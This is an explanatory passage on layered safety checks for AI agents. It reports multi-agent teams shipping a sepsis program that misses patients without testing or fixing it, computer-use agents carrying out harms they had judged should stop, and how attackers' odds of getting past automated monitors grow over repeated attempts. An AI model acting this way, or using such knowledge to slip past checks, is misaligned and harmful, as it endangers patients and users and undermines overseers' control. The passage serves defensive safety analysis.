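Developers can also ask agents to check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

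Teams usually built less safe programs than single agents did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for two other recent Claude models, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable ones. The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work, and tried using separate reviewers, fellow programmers, and the manager in that role. None of these arrangements reliably eliminated the difference, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

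The main cause appears to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same differences explained the gap much less clearly.

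The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it brought them within a few percentage points of that level for every model but one.

Nobody was attacking these teams, and all the models came from one company, so the results may not hold elsewhere. They do show that reviews can fail for a reason the formulas above leave out, because the formulas assume that every layer checks for the danger and stops it once detected. In these teams, often nobody examined the finished program, and the teams didn't always fix the problems they noticed.

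### From detection to correction

*SEAM* (2026) compared how often agents that operate a computer recognise a harmful task with how often they carry it out. When asked separately, agents that reasoned before answering said a harmful task should stop in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. Yet when they did the tasks, they carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to more than four-fifths of those.

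If software had enforced each agent's separate answer, the share of harms carried out would have fallen to between 2 and 10 per cent, but the software would also have stopped 9 to 15 per cent of similar, harmless tasks. Connecting existing warnings to something that stops the action may therefore be a simple improvement.

Detection also makes it possible to limit attempts. With two independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success, and each failure can set off an alarm. If the layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the average falls to about 17 failures. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 63 per cent with independent layers and 99.7 per cent with correlated ones. Shutting the attacker out after three failed attempts reduces those chances to 3 and 16 per cent. The limit has to cover everything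 one attacker can try, across all sessions.

Claude Code uses a limit of this kind. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user to approve its actions. This request may make the user more attentive for a while, but the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests that stopping the task would be safer when the possible harm is serious.

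Repairing a weakness stops the same attack from working again. If defenders notice each successful attack with probability $d$ and immediately fix the weakness behind it, an attacker can exploit that weakness $1/d$ times on average. That is twice if they notice half of the successful attacks, and 20 times if they notice 5 per cent.

A repair can be too narrow. Patched Go programs, for example, lost to new versions of the same attack, so a repair needs testing on attacks that the repairers haven't seen. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened its automated check, and Apollo tested the result on a separate set. In that set, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate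 fell from 12 to 7 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would fall from 72 to 52 per cent, so a repair of this size still needs a limit on attempts.

### Errors that nobody can undo

The benefit of correction depends on whether the harm is reversible. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $q$, that somebody notices in time with probability $d$, and that a corrected error costs $c$ while a lasting one costs $H$. The expected cost of an attack is:

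$$q\,\big[d\,c+(1-d)\,H\big]$$

With $q=0.055$, $d=0.9$, $c=1$ and $H=100$, the expected loss is 0.6, compared with 5.5 if nobody ever notices the attack. Good detection makes up for a fairly weak defence here. If the harm is irreversible, however, noticing the attack doesn't reduce the loss, so $c=H$ and the expected loss is 5.5 however good the detection is, though noticing can still prevent the next attack.

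Anthropic used a similar distinction to grade harmful actions by its agents. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0 out of 10, deleting records from a working database scored 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scored 10. A backup can restore the deleted records, but nothing can make the leaked code secret again. Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is also irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer can't recall released weights if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability, and that users who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards more easily.

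Irreversible actions therefore need the strictest checks before they happen, even if this causes more false alarms, while reversible ones can rely more on monitoring and repair. Anthropic's check partly follows this principle, since it is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private data outside the company. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. Judging by its own figures, these reviews will probably work better if the agent doesn't also ask the same people to approve hundreds of routine actions.
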